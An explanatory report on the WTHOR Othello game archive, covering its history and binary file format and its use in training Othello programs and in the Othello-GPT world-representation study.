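# WTHOR, the French Othello Federation's game archive, and its use from Othello programs to Othello-GPT

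## What is WTHOR, and how does it store a game?

WTHOR is a free archive of tournament games of Othello, a two-player board game. The French Othello Federation (Fédération Française d'Othello, or FFO) publishes it as a set of binary files, one for each year of play, with roughly 130,000 games in all. It is also known as the Thor database, after an MS-DOS Othello program that came with an early form of it. Players use the archive to study openings, and programmers use it to check their code and to train programs that predict human moves. It also supplied most of the human games that Kenneth Li and colleagues used in their 2022 study of Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style network that is given only lists of moves.

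WTHOR stores almost nothing about a game except its list of moves. The files don't record board positions or whose turn it was, so anyone who wants the board has to rebuild it by replaying the moves according to the rules.

### The rules of Othello

Othello took its present form in twentieth-century Japan, developing from a nineteenth-century English game, and has had a world championship every year since 1977. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), the source for this history, proved by computer that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

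Othello is played on an 8×8 board with 64 discs, each black on one side and white on the other. Two discs of each colour start on the four centre squares, with matching colours diagonally opposite, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of enemy discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking, and the player must flip every outflanked disc. A player must move if able to outflank, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side has a move, sometimes with squares still empty, and whoever has more discs wins. Columns are lettered a to h and rows are numbered 1 to 8. Black's four possible first moves are c4, d3, e6 and f5, which are equivalent by symmetry.

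### From Thor to WTHOR

Thor began in 1982–83 as an assembly-language program for the Tandy TRS-80, an early home computer. According to its manual, *Thor* (1994), a C version for PCs followed in late 1988, and version 3, from 1990, was the first to include a database of games. On 1 May 1993, the database held 16,091 games and took up 1,147,056 bytes, more than half of the 2 megabytes of free disk space the program required.

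The manual describes a tool for typing in those games. The usual paper record of an Othello game is a diagram of the board with a move number in each square. Thor let the user copy such a diagram, then replayed the game and reported any missing, repeated or illegal move. One button renumbered the later moves when the user had left one out, and another turned a game round when the players had used the wrong colours. The diagrams come from tournaments. Under the World Othello Federation's *World Othello Championships Rules* (2019), there should be enough table judges, where possible, to transcribe every game. The United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules* allow players to record their own games or have an associate do it.

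By the late 1990s, updates to the database were reaching programmers abroad. In the acknowledgements to *Keyano (Othello)* (1998), the program's developer, then in a games research group in Canada, thanked Bruno de la Boisserie for "THOR updates". Tronche identifies de la Boisserie as a former secretary of the French federation in *The Web directory for Othello / Reversi*.

*Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2017), which describes networks trained to predict the archive's moves, gives a different creation date, 1985. Its only reference for the database is the FFO's web page, which may be the source of the date. The manual lists no version of Thor between 1983 and 1988, so anything that existed in 1985 was probably a collection of games not yet attached to the program. Both dates could then be right, but this is an inference. For the database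 as a file that came with Thor, 1990 is the better-supported date, because it comes from the program's documentation and fits the sequence of versions around it.

The archive has since grown about eightfold. The blog post *Computer Reversi, Part 1.5* (2012) reported 107,473 games, after its programmer ran all the files through a set of Othello rules. The most recent exact figure in this report comes from Li and colleagues. *Study Othello*, an undated page of study tools from the World Othello Federation, gives a round number that agrees with it.

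| Date | Games | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 May 1993 | 16,091 | *Thor* |
| March 2012 | 107,473 | *Computer Reversi, Part 1.5* |
| 2017 | 119,339 | Liskowski and colleagues |
| 2022 | 132,921 | Li and colleagues |
| Undated | around 130,000 | World Othello Federation |

Except in the first row, the dates are publication dates, so the counts may be somewhat older. Growth has slowed from almost 5,000 games a year between 1993 and 2012 to about 2,400 a year over the next five years. Takizawa used 61,549 WTHOR games from 2001 to 2020. If that set was complete, about 70,000 of the 132,921 games fall outside those years, and most of these must date from before 2001. The database held only 16,091 games in 1993, so the FFO must have added about 50,000 pre-2001 games after that. Some came from tournaments in the later 1990s, and others may be older games that reached the archive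 late.

Descriptions of the archive's scope also differ. Liskowski and colleagues say it contains games by professional players in various French tournaments, while the World Othello Federation says it covers all the major Othello tournaments since 1977, the year of the first world championship. The World Federation is the more reliable source because it runs the world championship and refers players to these files as the record of it. The archive is called French mainly because the French Othello Federation publishes it.

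Programs made some of the moves in the archive. The code that the Othello program Zebra uses to search the database sorts games by whether they were played between two humans, a human and a program, or two programs (Andersson, 1999, *thordb.h*). Anyone who wants only human play should therefore check the players' names before using a game.

### The files, byte by byte

The official specification of the format exists only in French. The 2012 blogger translated its core with help from Google Translate and found it difficult. The developer of a more recent parser for the programming language Rust, docs.rs' *wthor 0.6.0*, also found it difficult. He or she calls the format "rather archaic" and makes few assumptions about what the data mean because the translated specification is imprecise. The layout itself is not in doubt, since both programmers describe the same fields in the same order, and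 the Rust parser checks the size of every file it opens against them.

A WTHOR archive has three kinds of file. Each .wtb file holds the games of one year, such as WTH_2004.wtb for 2004. A .jou file lists the players (*joueurs*), and a .trn file lists the tournaments. A game file starts with a 16-byte header, followed by one 68-byte record per game. The table numbers the bytes in each record from zero.

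| Part | Bytes | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Header | 0–3 | Date of the file's creation: century, year, month, day |
| Header | 4–7 | N1, the number of games |
| Header | 8–9 | N2, zero in a game file |
| Header | 10–11 | Year of the games |
| Header | 12 | P1, board size: 0 or 8 for 8×8, 10 for 10×10 |
| Header | 13 | P2, type of games: 0 for ordinary games |
| Header | 14 | P3, "depth" |
| Header | 15 | Reserved |
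| Game | 0–1 | Number of the tournament |
| Game | 2–3 | Number of the Black player |
| Game | 4–5 | Number of the White player |
| Game | 6 | Black's real score |
| Game | 7 | Theoretical score |
| Game | 8–67 | Up to 60 moves, one byte each |

WTHOR stores numbers longer than one byte in little-endian order, with the lowest byte first. Tournament number 300 is stored as the bytes 44 and 1, because 44 + 1 × 256 = 300. A program that reads the two bytes in the opposite order gets 11,265, which matches no tournament.

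Since every record has the same length, a file of N games on the ordinary 8×8 board takes exactly 16 + 68N bytes. A year with 3,000 games makes a file of 204,016 bytes, and all 132,921 games fit into about 9 megabytes. The game parser in docs.rs' *wthor 0.6.0* multiplies the number of games in the header by 68 and rejects the file if the result does not match the number of bytes that follow. The format also allows a 10×10 board, where 96 squares are open at the start and each record takes 104 bytes. Thor's 1993 database was already nearly as compact as WTHOR. It works out at 71 bytes per game, and the names of players and tournaments may well account for the excess over 68.

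Game files identify players and tournaments by number, and each number is a position, counting from zero, in a separate list of names. Each name takes up 20 bytes in the player list and 26 in the tournament list, including a zero byte at the end, so a player's name can have up to 19 characters and a tournament's up to 25. The lists have the same 16-byte header as the game files, but the number of names is in N2, and N1 is zero. No header field distinguishes the two lists, so the parser in docs.rs' *wthor 0.6.0* uses the file's length to tell them apart. It reads the text as ISO-8859-1, an older encoding that covers accented French letters. A program that expects UTF-8 will fail to decode some names correctly.

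### Turning bytes back into a game

Each move is the number of a square, from the formula column + 10 × row, where column a counts as 1 and column h as 8. The corner a1 is 11, h1 is 18, a8 is 81 and h8 is 88. To decode a byte, divide by ten: the quotient is the row and the remainder the column. The drawn game that Takizawa gives as an example of perfect play begins f5 d6 c3 d3 c4. In WTHOR those five moves would be

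56, 64, 33, 34, 43

and the remaining moves would follow in the same way. These numbers give no colours. To find out what the board looks like after c4, a program has to start from the opening position and play the moves:

1. Black's f5 flips the white disc on e5.
2. White's d6 flips d5.
3. Black's c3 flips d4.
4. White's d3 flips d4 back.
5. Black's c4 flips d4 once more.

Black now has six discs and White has three. The disc on d4 has changed colour three times in five moves, although the number for d4 is not in the list.

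Replaying a game is also the only way to learn who made each move, because WTHOR does not mark passes. When a player has no legal move, the next byte is another move by the opponent. A program that assigns odd-numbered moves to Black and even-numbered ones to White will therefore mislabel moves after the first pass. The documentation of an earlier version of the Rust library, docs.rs' *wthor 0.4.1*, warns of this, and the library can work out the players by stepping through each game. Players may pass only when they have no legal move, so only one assignment of moves to players is consistent with the list. To find it, a program can check before every byte whether the side to move has a legal move, and switch sides if it does not.

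Games that end before the board is full leave some of the 60 move bytes at zero, and a program reading the file should skip them. Liskowski and colleagues extracted 6,874,503 positions, each with the move the player chose, from 119,339 games. That comes to 57.6 moves per game, so the average record has about 2.4 unused bytes.

Every game in the archive opens with f5. Real players also choose the other three legal first squares, so whoever prepared the files evidently rotated or reflected those games to a common orientation. This helps with studying openings, because each opening is then recorded in only one way, but readers cannot tell from the files which first square a player really used. A program trained only on WTHOR also gets no examples of games that start with c4. Another problem is that a valid byte is not always a legal move. The docs.rs parser accepts 44, 45, 54 and 55, the four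 centre squares, which are occupied from the start and so can never be played. It checks only that a byte names a square, so confirming that a move is legal requires replaying the game.

### The real score

Byte 6 holds Black's score. Empty squares count for the winner, as in the world championship, so the score can be higher than the number of black discs on the final board. If Black wins 44–8, the twelve empty squares go to Black and the byte holds 56. If Black loses 13–35, the sixteen empty squares go to White and the byte holds 13. A draw is always stored as 32. White's score is not stored separately because the two scores add up to 64.

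Other tournaments count differently. Under United States Othello Association rules, each player normally scores only their discs on the board, so the first of those games would be recorded as 44–8. The winner is the same, but the margin in WTHOR may differ from the one in a tournament report, so anyone training a program to predict margins has to pick one convention and convert scores that use the other.

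The 2012 blog post *Computer Reversi, Part 1.5* used these scores to test a new implementation of the rules. It ran every game through the code and compared the final score with the one on file. If more than 100,000 games matched, the code was very likely correct. The post could not make sense of the scores of 406 of the 107,473 games, about one in 265. In all of these, the moves stop while a player could still move.

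Time forfeits are one possible explanation for the 406 games. Under the American rules, a player who runs out of time loses but gets two more minutes to play the game out. If the opponent then fails to finish with a majority of the discs, the official result is 32–31. If the same player runs out of time again, play stops and the result is 64–0, whatever the position. Such a game would end with legal moves left and a score that no replay could produce. This is a guess, and an incomplete transcript would look much the same in the file. A 32–31 result could also look like a draw, if the person who entered the game copied Black's 32 from the results sheet. The errors are too few to matter for most purposes, but anyone who tests a program's rules on WTHOR should expect some failures caused by the records rather than the program.

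### The theoretical score

The next byte holds the theoretical score, which is the result the game would have had if both players had played perfectly from a fixed late point onward. If that point is after move 44, for example, 16 squares are still empty, since a full game has 60 moves. From there a computer can follow every line of play to the end and find the exact result. Thor itself searched the end of a game in stages, first for any winning move, then for the one that won by the most, and if every move lost, for the one that lost by the least.

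Suppose Black would win 36–28 with perfect play by both sides after move 44, but plays badly near the end and loses 30–34. The record then holds a real score of 30 and a theoretical score of 36. Someone who ranks openings by results alone would count this game against Black's opening, but the theoretical score shows that Black was still winning with 16 squares left to fill. Zebra's code stores both numbers for each game, and Andersson calls them Black's "actual" and "corrected" scores.

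The theoretical score corrects only for mistakes made after the computer takes over. A blunder at move 30 affects both scores, and nothing in the record distinguishes it from a bad opening. The gap between the real and theoretical scores also shows only the net effect of later mistakes. If Black gives away six discs at move 50 and White gives them back at move 54, the two scores agree, and the last 16 moves look flawless.

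The point where perfect play begins may differ between files. It is most likely recorded in the header's P3 byte, perhaps as a number of empty squares, but the translated specification labels this byte only "depth". The Rust library's developer found the specification too unclear to give P3 a plainer name in *wthor 0.4.1*, and *wthor 0.6.0* leaves the value out of its output. If P3 does record that point, theoretical scores from years with different P3 values assume perfect play from different stages of the game. A calculation that starts earlier removes more of the players' mistakes, so it is worth checking P3 before pooling theoretical scores from the whole archive.

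## How have Othello programs used the archive?

Programmers have used WTHOR in four ways. Some programs let players look up openings and past games in it. Programmers also replay its games to check their code, train programs on it, and test trained programs against moves that people played. But the strongest engines (the parts of programs that choose moves) have learned mainly from games between programs. As training data, the archive has been more useful for predicting what people will play than for making engines stronger.

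### Looking up games and checking code

The original Thor program came with an opening library of about 15 kilobytes, stored separately from its much larger database of games. The separation suggests that the games were mainly for the user to study.

Several later programs read the same database. The World Othello Federation's list of study tools that give access to the games includes SAIO, Othello Expert, Smart Othello and WZebra, which is by Zebra's developer, Andersson. WZebra has had no update since 2006 but is still the most downloaded Othello program, according to the federation. SAIO, by the three-time Italian champion Benedetto Romano, combines the database with one of the strongest engines. A player who reviews a game with such a program can see both the engine's score for a move and how often tournament players chose it.

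Popular openings are not always sound. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, reports that programs found flaws in some commonly played openings when they extended their opening books (stores of known positions and replies) by playing against themselves.

The post *Computer Reversi, Part 1.5* reports replaying the archive to test a program's rules. The quality of play doesn't matter for this test, which needs only legal moves and correct final scores. The post also suggests using the archive to build opening books.

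### What the strong programs of the 1990s learned from

Michael Buro's Logistello dominated computer Othello for several years and beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in August 1997. Buro's descriptions of its training data mention only games between programs. *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995) describes about 60,000 games that early versions of Logistello and another program, REV, played over two years. The programs played all openings of seven moves, most of which led to unbalanced positions, and had only five to ten minutes of thinking time.

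These games trained Logistello's evaluation function, which estimates how likely the side to move is to win from a given position. The function adds up features of the position, such as who holds the corners, and training sets the weight of each feature. Buro saw a statistical problem with using high-level games for this. A disc in a corner can never be flipped, so good players rarely give up a corner without getting something in return. In a collection of their games, the two sides' corners would be balanced most of the time, and training would give corners a small weight even though they matter a great deal. The early programs made enough bad mistakes to show how much losing a corner reduces the chance of winning.

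In *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* (1999), Buro is more favorable to game databases. He says that a program can learn the finer points from games between good players, and that a programmer could tune a first version on games with at least one good player. But he adds that the training set also needs serious mistakes that the opponent punishes. By then Logistello had about 1.5 million weights, which Buro fitted to about eleven million scored positions. His web page *LOGISTELLO* (2002) gives the size of the training set as 17 million positions. None of these accounts names the Thor database as a source. The 2002 page offers about 37,000 games from the program's opening book in the WTHOR format, so a file in that format may contain program games unrelated to the French federation.

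Keyano, a Canadian program of the same period, did use the Thor database. *Keyano Unplugged* (1997), by its developer Mark Brockington, describes a collection of games from Thor and from the Internet Othello Server, where programs and people played online. The collection included games by human world champions and strong programs, and Brockington had corrected the endings by computer. Keyano's opening book, search and evaluation function all drew on game databases. Since even good players make mistakes once they are winning easily, Keyano checked alternatives to the moves in each game before storing a new position in its opening book.

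Brockington does not say how much of the collection came from Thor, so Thor's contribution to Keyano's strength is unclear. For the evaluation function, Brockington preferred games played by computers, partly for the same reason as Buro. For example, a disc on an X-square, the square diagonally next to a corner, often lets the opponent take the corner, but strong players know when the sacrifice is worth it. In a database of only their games, moves to X-squares turn out reasonably well, so a program trained on it would play them too readily.

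### Learning from the moves people chose

A program can also learn from the moves players chose, without using the game's result. This method, called preference learning, adjusts an evaluation function so that the board after the chosen move scores higher than the board after each legal move the player rejected. A game record lists only the moves played, but a program can work out the rejected moves from the rules. *Imitating play from game trajectories* (Runarsson and Lucas, 2012) applied preference learning to games from the French federation's competitions, and *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello* (Runarsson and Lucas, 2014) developed the method further.

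Write φ(s) for the list of features of a board s, and w for the list of weights, so that the board's score is w · φ(s). If the player moved to board s⁺ and could have moved to s⁻, training aims for

w · (φ(s⁺) − φ(s⁻)) ≥ 1

A position with seven legal moves gives six such comparisons. The 1 on the right is an arbitrary margin that makes the decisions more clear-cut. No set of weights can satisfy every comparison, because players sometimes choose differently in the same position.

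Runarsson and Lucas tried two sets of features. The simpler set has 192 weights, one for each state (empty, black or white) of each of the 64 squares, so it cannot represent how the value of one square depends on what is on another. The richer set has a separate weight for each pattern of discs on a group of four to six squares, which lets it represent such dependencies within the group. A group of four squares, for example, has 3⁴ = 81 patterns. The program used 15 such groups, with 6,561 weights in total, and applied each group in all eight rotations and reflections of the board.

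They trained on 1,000 games and tested on another 1,000, together less than 2% of the archive. The best version predicted 53.0% of the human moves. It used the richer features and swapped the colours whenever White was to move, so that both players' moves trained the same weights. Its accuracy fell to around 40% in the middle of the game, when players have more legal moves.

Runarsson and Lucas also used the same games to train a function to predict the result, using least squares temporal difference learning. It predicted human moves much less well than preference learning did. With the simpler features, it learned that corners are valuable but not that the squares beside them are dangerous. They link this to the method doing better late in the game. By then, the player who took the corner may well have flipped the discs beside it too, so the board no longer shows that playing there was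 a mistake. Preference learning found both rules, presumably because strong players avoid those squares when they can. This caution made expert games a poor source for Buro, but it is useful to a method that learns from players' choices.

The resulting player was also strong. In a tournament of 17 evaluation functions that looked only one move ahead, it beat every opponent head to head. It beat its closest rival, which had learned by competing against other programs, by 1,134.5 points to 865.5, but the rival did better against weak players. Runarsson and Lucas suggest that the rival's training had included plenty of weak play, while their own program had trained only on games between strong players and so had encountered fewer of the positions that poor moves lead to.

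### Training on the whole archive

Three years later, Liskowski and colleagues used far more of the archive to train convolutional networks, a kind of neural network best known for recognising images. The networks received the board as two 8×8 grids, one for each player's discs, and chose among the 60 squares open at the start of the game. The researchers began with 6,874,503 examples, each consisting of a position and the move played there. Removing exact duplicates left 4,880,413. They then added every rotation and reflection and removed duplicates again, which brought the total to 39,019,056.

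No program could predict all of these moves. If 100 players reach the same position, and 60 of them play c4 while 40 play d3, the best possible guess is right 60 times. Such disagreements limit accuracy to 91.16% on the original examples. Without the repeats, the limit rises to 97.49%, because the 100 examples above would shrink to two and popular opening positions would count for much less. Both limits probably overstate how predictable people are. Judging by the counts, more than half of the distinct positions occur only once in the archive, and these count as fully predictable even if another player would have chosen a different move.

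The best single network, with eight convolutional layers, predicted 62.7% of the moves. Averaging ten such networks raised this to 64.0%. (One passage in the paper gives 64% for the single network, but the results table gives 62.7%.) Adding symmetries to the training examples and removing repeats raised the accuracy of a basic version of the network from 58.1% to 60.5%. Much deeper networks, of types that had done well on photographs, did no better than the eight-layer one.

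The networks also learned which moves are legal. The basic eight-layer network received no list of legal moves, yet its top choice was legal in 99.99% of positions. However, it received the board as input, which makes the task much easier than working from a list of the moves played so far.

The rise from 53.0% to 62.7% doesn't cleanly measure how much better the networks were, because the two teams tested on different moves and Liskowski and colleagues drew on more than 100 times as many games. They also split their examples by position, whereas Runarsson and Lucas kept the training games and test games apart. Two successive positions from one game could therefore be split between training and test. So could a position and its mirror image, since the paper describes no step to keep them together. If they weren't kept together, almost every test position would have a rotated or reflected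 copy, labelled with the right answer, among the 95% of examples used for training.

This may have raised the test score, but probably not by much. Accuracy on the training examples was typically within one percentage point of accuracy on the test, and so far below the 97.49% ceiling. A network that could not memorise the positions it trained on would gain little from seeing near-copies of them in the test. Testing it on whole games kept out of training would show whether the score was inflated. The network also won 93.9% of its games against the preference-learning program, so the evidence for its advantage over the earlier method does not depend only on how the data was split.

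### Predicting people and beating Edax

Liskowski and colleagues also played the single network against Edax, a strong open-source program that combines tables of pattern values with search. The network took the current board as input and played the legal move with the highest probability, without searching. Edax searched 1 to 5 ply ahead. Each match had 2,000 games from 1,000 opening positions. The players swapped colours, and a draw counted as half a win.

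| Edax's search depth | Network's score against Edax | Human moves that Edax predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ply | 87.5% | 47.9% |
| 2 ply | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| 3 ply | 34.7% | 55.2% |
| 4 ply | 19.8% | 59.8% |
| 5 ply | 10.3% | 59.7% |

At 5 ply, Edax took almost 90% of the points against the network but predicted fewer human moves, 59.7% to the network's 62.7%. Searching 5 ply instead of 4 roughly halved the network's score but did not improve Edax's predictions. Playing well and predicting human moves are therefore different goals, although they overlap. Edax matched more human moves as its search deepened from 1 to 4 ply, as one would expect if strong players often find the good moves.

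The networks show a similar pattern. Over most of the range between 57% and 64% prediction accuracy, each extra percentage point of accuracy went with a score about 3.4 percentage points higher against 1-ply Edax. But averaging ten networks improved accuracy by 1.3 points and raised the score only from 87.5% to 87.6%. Liskowski and colleagues suggest that better prediction may stop improving play at around 63% accuracy, though they say this result could be an outlier.

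One reason for the gap is that people make mistakes. A good predictor has to reproduce the common ones, and a program that finds a better move than the player did has still predicted wrongly. Another reason is that a position may have several equally good moves, so even a program that plays perfectly may choose a different one from the player.

The researchers let 5-ply Edax replace the network for one quarter of the game at a time, and the later quarters brought larger gains. Near the end, a search of five moves often reaches the final position and can count the discs. Edax at 3 ply also took slightly less time per move than the network and won about two thirds of the points. The network's time per move was based on handling 256 positions at once, and for a single position it was 5 to 20 times slower.

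### Games made for training

The best Othello programs are much stronger than any human, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, so a developer who wants a strong engine now has little reason to copy people. Games played by programs have taken the place of human games. For *Egaroucid Free Training Data*, Takuto Yamana's engine, Egaroucid, played 52 million games against Edax, almost 400 times as many as WTHOR contains. Each game began with between 8 and 59 random moves, with a million games for each number. Yamana chose random openings to get a wide variety of results, and recommends leaving the positions from the random phase out of training.

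Buro used much the same remedy in the 1990s. Forcing the programs into unusual openings produces the lopsided positions that good players avoid, which provide evidence of how much a bad position hurts a player. A second set from Yamana, released in February 2025, has about 25.5 million positions with scores. It includes 500,000 positions for every number of discs from 14 to 63, so no stage of the game after the opening is short of examples. Developers can't get more tournament games on demand to fill such gaps.

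Some programs need no outside games. Norelli (2021) showed that the approach of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, also works for Othello.

More recently, Takizawa drew on the archive in the study that solved Othello. The games alone could not have established the result of perfect play, because they contain only the moves that people chose. A proof must also rule out every better move that nobody played, which requires a computer search.

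## How did Li et al. use the archive to study Othello-GPT?

Liskowski and colleagues trained their networks to predict the next move from the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave their network, Othello-GPT, only the moves played so far. They wanted to find out how it picks a legal next move.

The network might have memorised surface statistics, meaning correlations such as which squares players often take after which others. Or it might have a world model, an internal representation of the process that produced the data. In Othello, this would be a representation of the board, which determines the legal moves given whose turn it is. Toshniwal and colleagues had already trained a network on chess transcripts and found that its predictions seemed to track the board, but they didn't look for the board inside the network. Li and colleagues chose Othello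 for that search because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

Li explains the study with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an article in The Gradient. A crow outside a window can't see the Othello board but hears the players call out their moves. After a while it starts calling out moves too, almost all of them legal. One day a player finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the position on the board. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. The seeds represent what the experiments look for with probes and change with interventions.

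### From game records to tokens

Othello-GPT has eight layers. It represents each move in the transcript as a list of 512 numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Eight attention heads per layer bring in information only from earlier moves. After the last layer, the network turns the newest move's activations into a probability for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the move that came next in the record gets a higher probability.

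The network never receives the board, the rules, the colours of the discs, the result of the game or the layout of the squares. Each square is a numbered token, and all the weights start at random, so the network starts with no information that c4 is next to b4. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, by contrast, has the structure of the board and the rules built in.

A WTHOR move needs only a small conversion to become a token. Li and colleagues number the squares a1 to a8, then b1 to b8 and so on, skipping the four centre squares. For column c and row r, the position among all 64 squares is

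8 × (c − 1) + r

and the token number is this figure minus the number of centre squares that come earlier. The square f5, which is byte 56 in WTHOR, has c = 6 and r = 5. That gives 45, and all four centre squares come before it, so f5 is the 41st token. The five opening moves from Takizawa's drawn game, stored in WTHOR as 56, 64, 33, 34, 43, become

41, 28, 19, 27, 20

By the same count, a4 is the 4th token and h6 is the 58th. One version of the paper gives h6 as the 62nd, its place among all 64 squares. The paper also treats letters as rows, so c4 is below b4 instead of beside it. This mirrors the board across a diagonal but doesn't change the starting position or the rules.

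WTHOR leaves out passes, so a network trained on its move lists also has to infer which player made each move. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes an extra token, numbered 0, for passing, but a transcript copied straight from WTHOR would not contain it.

### The championship and synthetic games

The championship dataset combines 7,605 games from liveothello.com with 132,921 from ffothello.org, the French federation's site. Li and colleagues don't mention WTHOR in the paper or in their code repository, likenneth's *Othello World*, but the second group almost certainly came from it. The World Othello Federation sends players to the French federation's site for the WTHOR files, Liskowski and colleagues cite a page on ffothello.org for the database, and the number of games fits the archive's growth. WTHOR therefore supplied about 95% of the championship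 dataset.

"Championship" is a loose label for these games, which come from tournaments in general and include some played by programs. Li and colleagues describe the moves as those of expert human players, which is probably true of many games but is not a condition for inclusion in WTHOR.

They shuffled the two collections together and split them 8:2 into training and validation games. Many liveothello.com games are also in WTHOR, so some validation games probably had a copy in the training set. The duplicates can't have affected the results much, because only about 5% of the games came from liveothello.com. If anything, they made the network trained on human games look slightly better than it was.

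| | Championship | Synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training games | about 112,400 | 20,000,000 |
| Validation games | about 28,100 | 3,796,010 |
| How the moves were chosen | By players trying to win | At random among legal moves |

Li and colleagues describe the synthetic games as a uniform sample of all the ways a game can end. Nanda describes a simpler method, a random choice among the legal moves at every turn. The two methods would produce somewhat different games, because a uniform sample of endings favours moves that leave more ways for the game to continue. The trained network's predictions fit Nanda's description better, because in the games Nanda examined, the network gave each legal move nearly the same probability.

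### How often each network breaks the rules

At every step of every validation game, Li and colleagues gave each network the moves so far and checked whether its top prediction for the next move was legal.

| | Untrained | Championship | Synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal-move rate | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Best linear probe error | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Best nonlinear probe error | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

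An illegal-move rate of 5.17% comes to about three illegal moves per game. At 0.01%, the network trained on random games would make about one every 170 games. Both trained networks do far better than the untrained one, but only the network trained on random games has come close to mastering the rules.

To test whether memorised games could explain this, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million synthetic games. They excluded games that opened with c4, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The new network made illegal moves 0.02% of the time, although the test games were not in its training data. It could not have been repeating whole games from memory, but it might still have used a large set of rules of thumb, so the researchers then looked inside the network.

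### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. Li and colleagues recorded the activations after each move, worked out the true board from the rules, and trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They trained the probes on four fifths of these examples and tested them on the rest. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time.

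A linear probe adds up the 512 activations with a fixed set of weights for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer in between, which lets it detect combinations of activations. If x is the list of activations, the two kinds of probe compute

linear: softmax(W x)

nonlinear: softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

where the W's are tables of learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

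With its extra layer, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could work out the board on its own from traces of the moves in the network's activations. As Nanda points out, its success would then reveal little about the network. The untrained network provides a check, because its activations also carry traces of the moves. On that network, the nonlinear probe's error was 25.4%, hardly better than the linear probe's 26.7%. The much lower errors on the trained networks must therefore come mostly from something those networks learned.

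The network trained on human games learned to represent part of the board. The best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, or about six per board, compared with about one per board for the synthetic network. A better probe might find more, so 9.4% is an upper limit on the share of squares the network fails to represent. Linear probes did poorly on both networks, and Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later got linear probes to work on the synthetic network by changing what the probes were trained to predict.

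After the first layer, the nonlinear probe's error is similar for the two networks, at 12.8% for the championship network and 11.3% for the synthetic one. The championship network's error is lowest at layer 4 and rises back to 12.4% by layer 8, while the synthetic network's error keeps falling until layer 7. The synthetic network's middle and later layers evidently process the board state in ways the championship network never learned.

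These gaps are not due to luck in fitting the probes. Li and colleagues repeated the probe experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the error rates was never more than 0.10 percentage points. But they probably did not retrain Othello-GPT each time, since training it takes eight graphics processors in the default setup. A second network trained on the same human games might give somewhat different figures.

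Li et al. also found that moderately sized probes predicted a square's state most accurately when that state had lasted for some time, but not too long. Information about a newly flipped disc seems to take a few moves to settle, and it fades if the disc then stays unchanged for long.

The geometry of the probes also provides evidence. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights as one dot per square and joined the dots of neighbouring squares. The dots formed a recognisable grid for the trained networks. In The Gradient, Li compares the synthetic network's grid to a cloth draped over a ball. This evidence is weaker than the error rates because the untrained network's probes also formed a grid, though a more jumbled one.

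### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the representation and checked whether the predicted moves changed too. The experiment has five steps:

1. Give the network a partial game and let the probe read the board, B.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. Call the resulting board B′ and work out its legal moves.
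3. Stop at a middle layer and adjust the newest move's activations, a little at a time, until the probe reads B′.
4. Let the next layer run, make the same kind of adjustment to its output, and continue in this way to the last layer.
5. Compare the moves the network now predicts with the legal moves on B′.

Step 3 uses gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activations change:

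x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each adjustment. Step 4 is needed because later layers also use the activations of earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. In one example, the researchers changed the disc on c4 at layer 5, but the probe's reading returned to the original colour after layer 6. The change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers.

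The starting layer also matters, because the first few layers don't yet represent the board reliably, and a change near the end leaves the network too little computation to work out new moves from the changed board.

Li and colleagues tested the intervention in 1,000 cases with ordinary boards and 1,000 with boards that no legal game can reach, such as those with two separate blocks of discs. No sequence of moves leads to the unreachable boards, so they test whether the intervention merely switches the network to a different sequence. The researchers counted as an error each legal move that the network left out and each illegal move that it included. As a baseline, they compared the network's original predictions with the legal moves on the changed board.

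Versions of the paper give different figures:

| Boards | Average errors without intervention | Average errors with intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, one version | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable, same version | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary, another version | 2.23 | 0.22 |
| Unreachable, that version | 1.76 | 0.18 |

Part of the difference may come from different ways of counting predicted moves. The version with the higher intervention errors counts every square whose probability is above 1/(2N), where N is the number of legal moves on the changed board. Nanda and colleagues, who adopted Li's setup and also report 0.12, instead count the N most likely squares. Either way, the intervention removed roughly 90% to 98% of the errors. Interventions based on linear probes did worse than no intervention.

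These figures almost certainly describe the synthetic network, although Li et al. do not name the model in their main account. Their worked example of an intervention uses the synthetic network, and Nanda and colleagues, who also used it, report a baseline of 2.723, close to Li et al.'s. The strongest evidence that Othello-GPT uses a board representation therefore comes from the network trained on random games, and there is no matching error figure for the network trained on WTHOR.

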